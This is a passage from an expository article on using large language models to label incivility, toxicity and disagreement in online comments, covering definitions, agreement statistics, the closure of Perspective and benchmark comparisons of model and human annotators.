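# Large language models as annotators of incivility and disagreement in online text

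## Incivility, disagreement and how text is labelled

Content analysis is the systematic labelling of texts so that researchers can count what is in them. Communication scholars and political scientists use it to study conflict online, such as how often people insult one another under news articles, which topics draw abuse, and whether long arguments turn nastier than short ones. People did the labelling until the 2010s, when automatic classifiers took over part of it. Researchers now increasingly use large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, because they can label text at scale. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments, a volume that had earlier taken a large crowd of human raters.

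A count of uncivil comments is only as accurate as the labels it is based on. Online conflict is hard to label because rudeness and disagreement often appear in the same comment. An annotator, whether a person or a model, who mistakes disagreement for rudeness will label ordinary arguments as hostile, and this error can end up in published findings about how people debate.

### Tone, substance and disagreement

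*Online and uncivil?* (Coe, Kenski and Rains, 2014), a content analysis of more than 6,400 comments on a local newspaper's website, defines incivility as a needlessly disrespectful tone towards a discussion forum, its participants or its topic, whatever the opinion expressed. Many later studies adopted this definition. Disagreement means opposing another person's claim or position, politely or not. Four invented replies to the comment "The council should close Mill Street to cars" show the possible combinations of incivility and disagreement.

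| | Agrees | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Polite** | "Yes, and the shops there would do better for it." | "I don't think so. The buses need that street." |
| **Rude** | "Obviously. Only a moron would want traffic there." | "Stupid idea. The buses need that street, genius." |

In *Beyond Incivility*, Rossini (2022) defines a comment as uncivil if it has some feature, such as a vulgar word or an insult, whose removal would make it civil without changing its substance. Her coders labelled 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news. They marked disagreement when a comment diverged from the messages before it or openly opposed another commenter, so they had to read the comments in sequence. Coders can spot a swear word in a single comment, but they often need the earlier comments to recognise disagreement. In her data, the odds of incivility were about 1.3 times as high where there was disagreement,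 a real but modest association.

Muddiman (2017), in *Personal and Public Levels of Political Incivility*, separates personal-level incivility, which is impoliteness (shouting, swearing, name-calling), from public-level incivility, which breaks the norms of democratic process, for example by refusing all compromise or spreading misinformation. In two online experiments, with 258 and 1,024 Americans, participants rated one-sentence scenes from political life from 1 (extremely civil) to 5 (extremely uncivil). The ratings formed a separate cluster for each level. In the first experiment, impolite scenes averaged 3.88, public-level scenes 3.42 and civil scenes 1.68. The two levels were not very cleanly separated, however. In the second experiment, a statistical model with one kind of incivility fitted the ratings almost as well as a model with two. In the first, a scene in which politicians say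 their opponents are wrong on most issues grouped with the refusals to compromise, although it describes little more than disagreement. Politeness theory, on which the personal level is based, lists expressing disagreement among the acts that threaten another person's standing, so some of the confusion between disagreement and rudeness predates the use of computers to label text.

Rossini's main distinction is between tone and substance. Intolerant comments attack or exclude people because of their group, or deny them rights, and they can do so in polite language. Her example is the view that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote. She treats hate speech, which expresses hatred of a group or aims to humiliate its members, as one subtype of intolerance. Of the Brazilian comments, 37.8% were uncivil and 7.8% were intolerant. Rossini found that 48% of the intolerant comments were civil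 in tone, and that only about one in nine uncivil comments was intolerant. A search for rude language would therefore have missed much of the intolerance and returned mostly comments that were not intolerant.

How much incivility and intolerance overlap depends on the collection. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) applied the same distinction to 2,030 memes from a benchmark for hate detection. Of these, 31% were both uncivil and intolerant, 13% were only uncivil and 6% were only intolerant, so about a sixth of the intolerant memes were civil in tone. The vocabulary varies too. *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility* (Pendzel, Lotan and colleagues, 2024) uses "public-level incivility" to mean intolerance, but Muddiman meant something different by the term.

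The term "toxicity" comes from engineering rather than political theory. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, popularised it with Perspective, a free service that scored comments automatically. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the people who labelled the training data followed a looser rule, under which either condition was enough. They also doubt that toxic comments make people leave, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

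### From codebook to label

An annotation project starts with a codebook, the written definitions and rules that annotators apply. The codebook in *Collaborative human-AI risk annotation* (Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues, 2025) comes from an earlier study. It contains Coe, Kenski and Rains's definition of incivility and six categories with an example of each: name-calling, aspersion (disparaging an idea, plan or policy), accusations of lying, vulgarity, sneering at the way someone communicates, and a category for the rest.

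People then practise with the codebook. In that earlier study, a researcher and an assistant trained together over several sessions and labelled the same 45 comments to check whether they agreed. They gave the same label to 88% of them. The researcher labelled the rest of the 457 comments alone, so most of the labels reflect one person's judgement. These labels became the reference labels, often called gold labels, which researchers later use to judge a model.

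Larger projects pay crowd workers to label text. Pendzel and colleagues hired 125 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 13,000 political tweets as impolite, intolerant, both or neither. Candidates studied the codebook and some sample tweets, then had to label most of six test tweets correctly. In the main task, two of every fifteen tweets were controls, and the researchers banned workers who failed them. Three to five workers labelled each tweet, and the researchers kept the majority label and discarded tweets without a majority. Discarding these tweets makes the reference labels cleaner but the test easier, because it removes the tweets that workers disagreed on most. Annotators who label the same text differently, which is called annotator variation, are not necessarily careless, since people differ in what they find rude.

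A language model can work from the same codebook. The researcher gives the model a prompt, which is a text containing the definitions, a comment and a request for a label. Park and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The simplest contained only a request to classify the comment as civil or uncivil and explain the choice. A fuller prompt added the definition and the six categories. A "few-shot" prompt included labelled examples, and the most elaborate prompt also used a logged conversation in which a human coder had discussed training comments with the model.

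The model replies in text, and a script has to turn that text into a label. This can be difficult because a reply may hedge, mention both categories or ignore the requested format. Yue and Vance offered lettered options but still had to drop 198 threads from one sample because Claude Sonnet 5.5, another Anthropic model, failed to give a letter for at least one comment in each. In the dropped threads, 9% of comments were toxic, compared with 7.5% in the remaining sample. The difference is small, but it means that threads with unreadable answers may not be a random subset of the sample.

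### Yes-or-no labels and scores

A researcher can ask the model for an incivility score instead of a category. The researcher then chooses a threshold and labels every comment at or above it uncivil, rather than leaving the model to determine how bad a comment must be to count. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

The choice of labelling method matters a good deal. In the news comments that Yue and Vance studied, 7.6% counted as toxic under the human labels, which required at least half of a comment's raters to call it toxic or very toxic. When the models answered the raters' own question, with its four options from "very toxic" to "not toxic", Haiku flagged 22% of the comments and Sonnet, on a smaller sample, flagged 27%. Yue and Vance then had both models rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only the highest-rated ones, matching the number that were toxic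 under the human labels. This fixes how many comments are flagged, but not which ones. The rating prompt also used Perspective's definition of toxicity instead of the raters' wording, so any difference between the two methods may come from the definition as well as the format.

With open models, which researchers can run on their own machines, they can also use the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer as a score. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the two toxic answers a combined probability above one half for 57% of the comments, so a seemingly neutral cutoff of one half would have labelled most of the collection toxic.

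Perspective returned a score between 0 and 1, which Jigsaw had normalised against a test set that was half toxic and half not. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that 80% of comments with that score on a real forum are toxic. Researchers chose a toxicity threshold for each study. Pendzel and colleagues used 0.5, while Hartmann and colleagues note that others used 0.7 and that many papers did not report their threshold.

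### Measuring error and agreement

When a model labels comments that already have reference labels, each comment falls into one of four cells. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 comments are uncivil according to the reference labels, a prevalence of 10%.

| | Reference: uncivil | Reference: civil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: uncivil** | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| **Model: civil** | 20 | 810 | 830 |
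| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model over-flags incivility, applying the uncivil label 170 times when it appears only 100 times in the reference labels. Applying it fewer than 100 times would be under-flagging. The common measures all come from the same four cells of the confusion matrix.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of uncivil comments labelled harmless | 20 / 100 | 20% |
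| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless comments flagged as uncivil | 90 / 900 | 10% |
| Recall | Share of uncivil comments found | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 80 / 170 | 47% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 80 / (170 + 100) | 0.59 |
| Raw agreement | Share of comments with the same label from both | (80 + 810) / 1,000 | 89% |

More than half of the flags are wrong even though the false-alarm rate is only 10%, because there are nine times as many civil comments as uncivil ones. F1 for the uncivil label does not count the 810 civil comments that the model labelled correctly. Some papers therefore also compute F1 for the civil label (0.94 here) and report the average of the two, called macro F1, which is 0.76 here, compared with 0.59 for the uncivil label alone.

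Raw agreement flatters any annotator when one label is rare. Someone who called every comment civil without reading it would agree with the reference labels 90% of the time and beat the model. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model labels 17% of comments uncivil and the reference labels 10%. If the two sets of labels were independent, both would be "uncivil" for 0.17 × 0.10 = 1.7% of comments and both "civil" for 0.83 × 0.90 = 74.7%. Chance agreement is the sum, 76.4%. With raw agreement of 89%, kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53. The annotator who reads nothing has a kappa of exactly 0. Raw agreement and kappa also differ in real data. In the study by Herrmann and colleagues, an expert and a trained non-expert gave the same incivility label to 71% of memes,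 but their kappa was only 0.39. Two experts agreed on 88%, with a kappa of 0.77.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from the labels that differ:

α = 1 − (observed difference / difference expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha pools the labels of all annotators before calculating how much disagreement to expect by chance. In the example, the pool has 2,000 labels, 270 "uncivil" and 1,730 "civil". Two labels drawn at random from it differ with probability 2 × 270 × 1,730 / (2,000 × 1,999) = 0.234. The model and the reference labels differ on 11% of comments, so alpha is 1 − 0.11 / 0.234 = 0.53, almost the same as kappa. Researchers tend to choose alpha when they have more than two annotators, when some labels are missing, or when the labels form a scale.

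Both coefficients depend on prevalence. If 500 of the 1,000 comments were uncivil and the model still missed 20% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the civil ones, kappa would rise from 0.53 to 0.70 and precision from 47% to 89%, even though the model had not improved. Both coefficients also treat the reference labels as those of another annotator, so a kappa of 0.53 does not show whether most of the model's errors are missed incivility or false alarms.

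### Perspective and its closure

Much of the published research on online toxicity relies on one tool, Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 after a collaboration with Wikimedia and never charged for. It came to support 18 languages, publishers including the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 50 in which researchers used it to measure online discourse. Some of these researchers said they were studying political incivility or hate speech but relied on the toxicity score without mentioning the difference, although on congressional tweets the score's F1 against human incivility labels did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

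Jigsaw also retrained the model without a public record of every update, and nobody could go back to an older version. When another research team rescored a standard collection of text prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A researcher comparing scores from different years could have mistaken a change in the model for a change in how toxic online text was.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company handled access requests until February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to extend an old series of measurements with the same tool or check an old score by running the text through it again. Hartmann and colleagues have published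 Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, so a successor's scores can still be compared with those.

Yue and Vance expect language models to make the next measurements. When a model takes its definition from a prompt, a researcher can ask it to label incivility as Coe, Kenski and Rains define it, or intolerance as Rossini defines it, instead of settling for toxicity. But whoever writes the prompt then decides the definition. Hartmann and colleagues discuss open content-filtering models that work this way, and warn that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models.

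## How closely model labels match human labels

Language models reproduce human labels of incivility fairly well, but in most published comparisons they agree with human labels less closely than two trained people agree with each other. An overall score is a poor guide to a model's errors, because two models with nearly the same accuracy can label very different shares of the same comments as uncivil.

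### False alarms on protest tweets

*Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation* (González-Bustamante, 2024) compared 15 language models with Perspective on Spanish-language tweets about protests in Chile in 2019 and Argentina in 2020. Five coders labelled 1,000 tweets as toxic or nontoxic, with two coders per tweet, and agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.944). The models and coders received the same instruction, which contained Perspective's definition of toxicity. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so their ranking is out of date, but the benchmark still illustrates how to read such figures.

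GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, had the highest F1 of the language models, 0.844. It found nearly all the toxic tweets (recall 0.991), but more than a quarter of its flags were wrong (precision 0.735). The false-alarm rate follows from these figures and the accuracy, which was 0.804. If p is the share of tweets that are toxic, the relevant groups, as shares of all tweets, are:

- toxic tweets that GPT-4o flagged: 0.991p
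- harmless tweets that it flagged: 0.991p × (1 / 0.735 − 1) = 0.357p
- toxic tweets that it missed: 0.009p

The model wrongly flagged about 41% of harmless tweets. This rate can be calculated from its accuracy of 0.804, which means that errors make up 0.196 of all tweets. Errors also equal 0.366p, where p is the share of tweets that are harmful, so p is 0.535 and harmless tweets make up the remaining 0.465. False alarms make up 0.357 × 0.535 = 0.191 of all tweets, and 0.191 / 0.465 is about 41%.

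If GPT-4o had the same error rates on a forum where 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, it would flag 99 of the toxic comments and 370 of the 900 harmless ones. Only about one in five of the flagged comments would be toxic. The last two columns of the table below show the same calculation for other tools in the benchmark.

| Tool | F1 | Recall | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are right at 10% prevalence |
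|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.55 | 0.879 | 80% | 2% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 0.844 | 99% | 41% | 21% |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral (open model) | 0.835 | 81% | 15% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.762 | 99.8% | 71% | 13% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.70 | 0.704 | 54% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4o and Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral have almost the same F1, but GPT-4o's false-alarm rate is more than twice as high. Changing only the threshold for Perspective's scores, from 0.55 to 0.70, moved it from first to last among all the tools. At 0.70 it raised no false alarms but missed 46% of the toxic tweets.

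González-Bustamante's sampling method affects all of these numbers. He scored the full collection of more than 3.5 million tweets with Perspective, then drew equal shares from five score bands, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1. As a result, more than half of the sampled tweets were toxic. Many of the harmless ones had middling or high scores, which probably makes them harder to label than a typical harmless tweet, so GPT-4o's false-alarm rate in the full collection may have been well below 41%. The sampling also tends to favour Perspective. Perspective misses toxic tweets that it scores near zero, but only a fifth of the sample comes from the lowest band, whatever that band's share of the full collection.

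No tool agreed with the coders as closely as the coders agreed with each other. Kappa with the human labels, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.60 for GPT-4o, 0.66 for Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral and 0.77 for Perspective at its better threshold, compared with 0.94 between coders.

The ranking did not hold on other data. González-Bustamante (2024), in *TextClass Benchmark*, gave almost the same prompt to 24 models on balanced sets of toxic and harmless messages in four languages. Every language model beat Perspective, even though some of the English messages came from Wikipedia, which had also supplied training data for Perspective. The average F1 was 0.952 in English, 0.910 in Russian, 0.814 in German and 0.346 in Chinese. The model that did best in English, Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral, scored 0.524 in Chinese, where GPT-4o reached 0.751. A good result in one language is therefore weak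 evidence that a model will do well in another.

### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

In *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 measures on 3,862 hand-coded comments. The comments, from YouTube and Twitter, responded to videos from American television news, including partisan and satirical shows. The broad definition of incivility covered insults, inflammatory language, vulgarity, threats, sarcasm, shouting in capitals and calls to restrict people's rights, so it included some of what Rossini calls intolerance. According to the article's supplement, *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*, coders agreed on the incivility label for 84% of comments, with an alpha of 0.67, and nearly half of the comments were uncivil.

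Most of the word lists, which flag any comment containing a listed word, missed most uncivil comments. Four of the six lists found between 11% and 19% of the uncivil comments in a test set of 773 comments. These were the Hatebase list of hate terms, an incivility dictionary by Muddiman and Stroud, a list of offensive words from Google, and the swear words in LIWC, a commercial text-analysis program. Their flags were usually right, with precision from 0.72 to 0.94. A hostility dictionary that Ksiazek and colleagues built for news comments found 49% of the uncivil comments, with a precision of 0.76. A companion dictionary of civil words, which Stolwijk and colleagues used in reverse, gave the right label only 48% of the time. A classifier that Stolwijk and colleagues trained on part of the hand-coded data found 79% of uncivil comments, but 39% of its flags were wrong.

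The researchers tested the language models on the 3,089 comments in the training set, 49% of which were uncivil. The first four rows below show results from the same short prompt. For the last row, the researchers split the codebook into several long prompts, one for each indicator of incivility. The share of comments flagged is calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Share of comments flagged |
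|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31% | 13% | 78% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 38% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 10% | 74% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 7% | 72% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, codebook prompts | 6% | 53% | 70% | 73% |

Models with similar accuracy can give very different estimates of how common incivility is. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and GPT-4o differ by one percentage point in accuracy, but a researcher using Llama's labels would conclude that almost two thirds of the comments were uncivil, compared with a third using GPT-4o's.

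GPT-4o's errors here are also the reverse of those on the protest tweets, where it missed fewer than 1% of toxic tweets but flagged 41% of the harmless ones. The two studies differ in language, platform and definition, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. The definition probably plays a part, because coders who count sarcasm and capital letters will label many mild comments uncivil, and GPT-4o may have applied a stricter standard even though the prompt listed both. A model's tendency to over-flag or under-flag can change between studies, so researchers cannot reliably infer it from somebody else's benchmark.

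In a conference abstract, *Can we Automatedly Measure the Quality of Online Political Discussion?*, Stolwijk and colleagues reported that language models outperformed the best word list by only 0.08 in F1 for incivility. They also found that short prompts generally worked better than elaborate ones, and advised researchers to choose a model and prompt using one set of hand-coded comments, then test the choice on another. Trying many prompts on a single set tends to produce one that suits those comments but does worse elsewhere.

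### Agreement between people as a yardstick

People do not fully agree with one another when labelling text, so it is fairer to compare a model's agreement with people to the agreement between people than to expect perfect agreement. Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026) report both measures in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*. They studied hostility towards social groups, which is closer to intolerance than to incivility, in 2.86 million posts from TikTok, Truth Social and Twitter during the 2024 American election. They distinguished six kinds of hostile rhetoric, including blaming a group for social problems, denying its members' humanity and judging them with contempt.

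Two trained annotators labelled 100 posts for each kind and agreed with each other at a mean kappa of 0.643. The best of five small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, reached a mean kappa of 0.588 against the final human labels. The worst, Google's Gemma-3-1B, had a kappa of 0.011. It found 98% of the hostile posts, but only because it flagged nearly everything.

The kappas of 0.588 and 0.643 can be compared only roughly, because they come from different sets of posts and kappa depends on how common each label is. After the annotators' first round, the researchers added posts that GPT-5 had picked out as hostile and removed surplus harmless ones, until 262 of the 600 test items were hostile. The gap also varies by kind of hostility. For contemptuous judgement, the kind nearest to incivility, the annotators' kappa was 0.733 and Qwen's was 0.509, the widest gap of the six. For blaming a group,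 Qwen's 0.530 was higher than the annotators' 0.427.

Qwen wrongly flagged 104 of the 338 harmless test items (31%), as calculated from the published precision and recall for each kind of hostility. When the researchers ran it on the whole collection, however, it found each kind in no more than about 3% of posts on any platform, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary posts cannot have been much above 3%. The harmless test items must have been unusually difficult, probably because many were posts that GPT-5 had picked and the annotators had rejected. This is direct evidence that a false-alarm rate measured on an enriched sample can be far too high for the collection the sample came from, as may have happened with the protest tweets.

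### Texts that split people and models alike

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compare models with people without using reference labels. They argue that recent models and careful people are interchangeable as annotators in two observable respects: models agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, and both have trouble with the same texts.

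The researchers took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per task. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 (Mistral 7B) and April 2026 (GPT-5.5), labelled the texts. The three researchers, doctoral students trained in political science, served as the human coders. The coders and models used the same codebooks, which the researchers had reconstructed from the published articles with GPT-5.5's help. The coders did no practice rounds and did not discuss hard cases, because the models would not have had access to any understanding reached that way.

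Agreement between the three coders ranged from an alpha of 0.869 for negative campaigning to −0.022 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, which is slightly worse than chance. Nakamura and colleagues therefore divided the tasks into two groups, seven with an alpha above 0.4 and seven below it.

| | Higher-agreement tasks | Lower-agreement tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between each model and people, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
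| Models' raw agreement with a third coder where the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models' raw agreement with a third coder where the other two differ | 66% | 65% |

The first two rows support the claim of equal agreement for every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest. For the last two rows, the researchers excluded one coder and called a text clear if the other two gave it the same label and ambiguous if they didn't. They measured how often the models matched the excluded coder, repeated this for each coder and averaged the results. In the higher-agreement tasks, the models' agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

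The figure of 0.66 means that the models sided with the human majority on about two thirds of the texts that split the coders, compared with the half expected from tossing a coin. With three coders and two possible labels, if two coders disagree, the coder set aside must agree with one of them and so belong to the majority. Contested texts are harder to label, but many of them do seem to have a better answer, or at least a more popular one.

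Models also disagreed with one another more often on texts that split the human coders. Nakamura and colleagues measured this disagreement with 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of models answering yes. The measure is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. In the higher-agreement tasks, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. An 11-to-2 split among the models gives 0.26, so a large majority of the models often gave the same answer even on texts that divided the coders.

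Specialists also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. Five political scientists with expertise in two of the topics each labelled 20 texts, half of them texts on which the models agreed most (easy) and half texts on which they agreed least (hard). The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the easy texts and 60% on the hard ones. The researchers also recruited 165 Americans from an online panel as crowd coders, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one task. These coders agreed with the researchers less than the models did, even on the easy texts. On the easy texts that the specialists also labelled, crowd coders agreed with one another only 60% of the time. This matters for incivility research because much of its reference data comes from crowd workers, although some projects, such as Pendzel and colleagues', screen and train theirs.

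Some of the ambiguity came from the coding rules. In one task, coders judged whether officials advising American presidents during Cold War crises were discussing an adversary's domestic politics, and their alpha was only 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues then wrote a fuller codebook that set out what to include, what to exclude and how to treat mixed cases. With these rules, alpha between coders rose to 0.64 on the same texts, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer rules, which may have been too complex for such small models. The improvement is large, but it was measured on only one task, and the people who wrote the new rules had already labelled those 100 texts.

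### Whether human labels deserve precedence

Nakamura and colleagues argue that a mismatch between a model's label and the reference label has three possible explanations: the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or the text and the codebook allow both readings. Researchers normally record the mismatch as a model error, but comparing labels can't show which explanation is correct. If models agree with people as well as people agree with one another, and the mismatches are concentrated in texts that specialists also disagree about, the paper sees little reason to trust careful people over capable models on quality alone. Its authors would use disagreement between models to find contested texts for people to review, and would report a range of results to reflect any remaining ambiguity.

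The argument is persuasive against counting every difference between model and human labels as a model error. It gives less support to replacing human labels of incivility, partly because the human coders had not practised with the codebook. Such coders agree less than a trained team would, which makes the human standard easier for a model to reach, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge. They compared their own labels with existing ones in three tasks, and differed from the original annotators no more than from one another. They also repeated the comparison between models and humans with three codebooks written by other researchers. For nostalgic rhetoric in party manifestos, four original coders had a mean alpha of 0.56 with one another, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 with them. These checks make it unlikely that the three coders were careless, but they do not show how the models would compare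 with people who had practised together until they agreed.

Models have fallen well short of people on some tasks where people agree closely. On the protest tweets, coders with a kappa of 0.94 were far ahead of every model, although those models are now old. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports a similar result for descriptions of rituals. Two human coders had a mean kappa of 0.573 across six features, while the models' mean kappa with one another was 0.233. The gap was widest for synchronous singing. Ambiguity cannot explain much of that gap, since the human coders agreed almost perfectly on the feature, with a kappa of 0.92. A finding of equal agreement between people and models therefore applies to the tasks and models tested, and a researcher has to check it again for a new task or model.

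None of the 14 tasks measures incivility in online comments. Most concern topics, such as taxes, gun control or the enforcement of smoking bans. The closest is negative campaigning, in messages written by people playing politicians in a laboratory experiment. Attacking an opponent's record can be polite, so this task does not test whether an annotator can separate disagreement from rudeness. It was also very easy, and the agreement figures imply that the coders disagreed on only 2 of the 100 messages. In the other task about manner, emotive rhetoric, coders disagreed on 70 of 100 speeches. Unlike most of the 14 concepts, incivility depends on how people take a remark, and Perspective's definition of toxicity even includes a prediction about whether they will leave the discussion. Human reactions are therefore part of what the researcher wants to measure, which is a reason to value human labels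 even if they are not more consistent.

A model can agree with a human annotator as often as another human does and still make errors that lean one way. In an invented collection of 1,000 comments, Anna labels 100 uncivil. Ben also labels 100 uncivil, but he flags 30 that she considers civil and passes 30 that she considers uncivil. A model flags all of Anna's 100 and another 60. Ben and the model each differ from Anna on 60 comments, but the model differs only by flagging comments she considers civil.

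| | Ben compared with Anna | Model compared with Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with different labels | 60 | 60 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Comments flagged as uncivil | 100 | 160 |

The model has a higher kappa with Anna than Ben does, but it flags incivility 60% more often than she does because its differences from her, unlike Ben's, do not cancel out in the total. If the model's 60 extra flags were scattered at random, they would mainly inflate the total. If they followed some feature of wording that is common in arguments, the labels would make disagreement look ruder than Anna thinks it is. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o had biases of this size on the news comments, and the over-flagging that Yue and Vance found shows that newer models have them too.

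Two annotators can find the same comments hard to label and still label them differently, with one calling a borderline comment civil and the other calling it uncivil. To learn how a model resolves such cases, researchers need its miss rate and false-alarm rate separately, measured on a random sample of their own comments. If they are studying disagreement, they also need both rates separately for comments that oppose someone and comments that do not.

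## Comments on which human annotators differ

Reference labels usually give one answer per comment, even when annotators disagreed. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) and *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on comments that annotators labelled differently. Both used MD-Agreement, a collection of 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 American election and Black Lives Matter. Five trained annotators judged whether each tweet was offensive. They all agreed on 42% of the tweets, split four to one on 29% and three to two on 28%. Most research on annotator variation concerns offensive, toxic or hateful language rather than incivility, but all these labels depend on how a reader interprets a remark.

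### Why careful people give different labels

Some tweets in MD-Agreement are ambiguous. Two of the five annotators found "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)" offensive, and "metaphorically" can be read as either a disclaimer or part of the joke. Other tweets lack context. One annotator found "Come on man! Lock'em up!!! #maga" offensive, and it is unclear from the tweet who its writer wants locked up. Three found "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter" offensive. It is vulgar but insults nobody, so the label depends on whether swearing alone makes a tweet offensive.

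Labels also vary because annotators get tired, make mistakes, or hold different opinions shaped by their background, experience and culture, according to Alacam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025) in *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*. They found that annotators' ratings of their own confidence help to separate differences of opinion from uncertainty. An annotator who is sure of a minority label probably holds a different view, while an unsure one may have found the comment unclear.

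*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research, including *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap and colleagues, 2022), showing that how toxic people find a message correlates with their beliefs, identities and demographics. People can also rank ten comments in the same order of rudeness but draw the line in different places. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) calls this an annotator's sensitivity and measures it by how offensive a person rates a text compared with others who rated the same text.

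### What a majority vote hides

Suppose five people label the comment "Did you even read the article, genius?" and three of them call it uncivil. Under a majority vote its reference label is "uncivil", exactly as if all five had agreed. The label also depends on who happened to be on the panel. If 60% of all possible annotators find the comment uncivil, the probability that a new panel of five would reach the same majority is

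10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

so about one panel in three would produce the opposite reference label.

Annotators in MD-Agreement were more divided over tweets that the majority labeled offensive than over those it labeled inoffensive. Of the 3,368 tweets with an "offensive" majority, 41% were decided by three votes to two and 26% were unanimous. Of the inoffensive tweets, 23% were decided by three votes to two. The rule for combining votes therefore has a large effect on the share of tweets counted as offensive. That share is 31% by majority vote, 8% if all five votes are required, and 66% if one vote is enough.

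Keeping the votes avoids this problem. The comment above then has a label distribution of 0.6 uncivil and 0.4 civil, which a researcher can compare with a model's probabilities. The researcher can get those probabilities by prompting the model for its confidence in words, by reading off the probability that an open model assigns to each answer, or by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers.

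The simplest comparison is the gap between the two probabilities of "uncivil". Muscato and colleagues mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the human distribution P and the model's distribution Q with their midpoint M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

The sums are over all possible labels. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Three hypothetical models show what the measures add to a comparison of single labels.

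| | Probability of "uncivil" | Label | Gap | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 0.60 | uncivil | – | – |
| Model A | 0.95 | uncivil | 0.35 | 0.141 |
| Model B | 0.65 | uncivil | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Model C | 0.45 | civil | 0.15 | 0.016 |

A is right and C is wrong by the majority label, but C is closer to what the five people thought. Five votes give a rough estimate of opinion, with a standard error of about 0.22 here, so these measures are informative only when averaged over many comments.

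### Whether models reproduce the spread

Lu and colleagues asked twelve models, all from 2024 or earlier, whether each tweet was offensive. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 94% of unanimous tweets, 81% of tweets on which annotators split four to one, and 60% of those on which they split three to two. On the contested tweets, it matched the majority about as often as a randomly chosen member of the human panel, who would do so on 80% of the four-to-one tweets and 60% of the three-to-two tweets. Lu and colleagues nevertheless treat the fall in agreement as a weakness of the models.

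The published accuracy and F1 scores are enough to calculate how often each model flagged tweets with a given number of "offensive" votes.

| "Offensive" votes out of five | Tweets | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,669 | 5% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 2,043 | 19% | 29% | 36% | 54% |
| 2 | 1,673 | 39% | 51% | 63% | 73% |
| 3 | 1,389 | 59% | 74% | 84% | 87% |
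| 4 | 1,113 | 80% | 86% | 93% | 92% |
| 5 | 866 | 91% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

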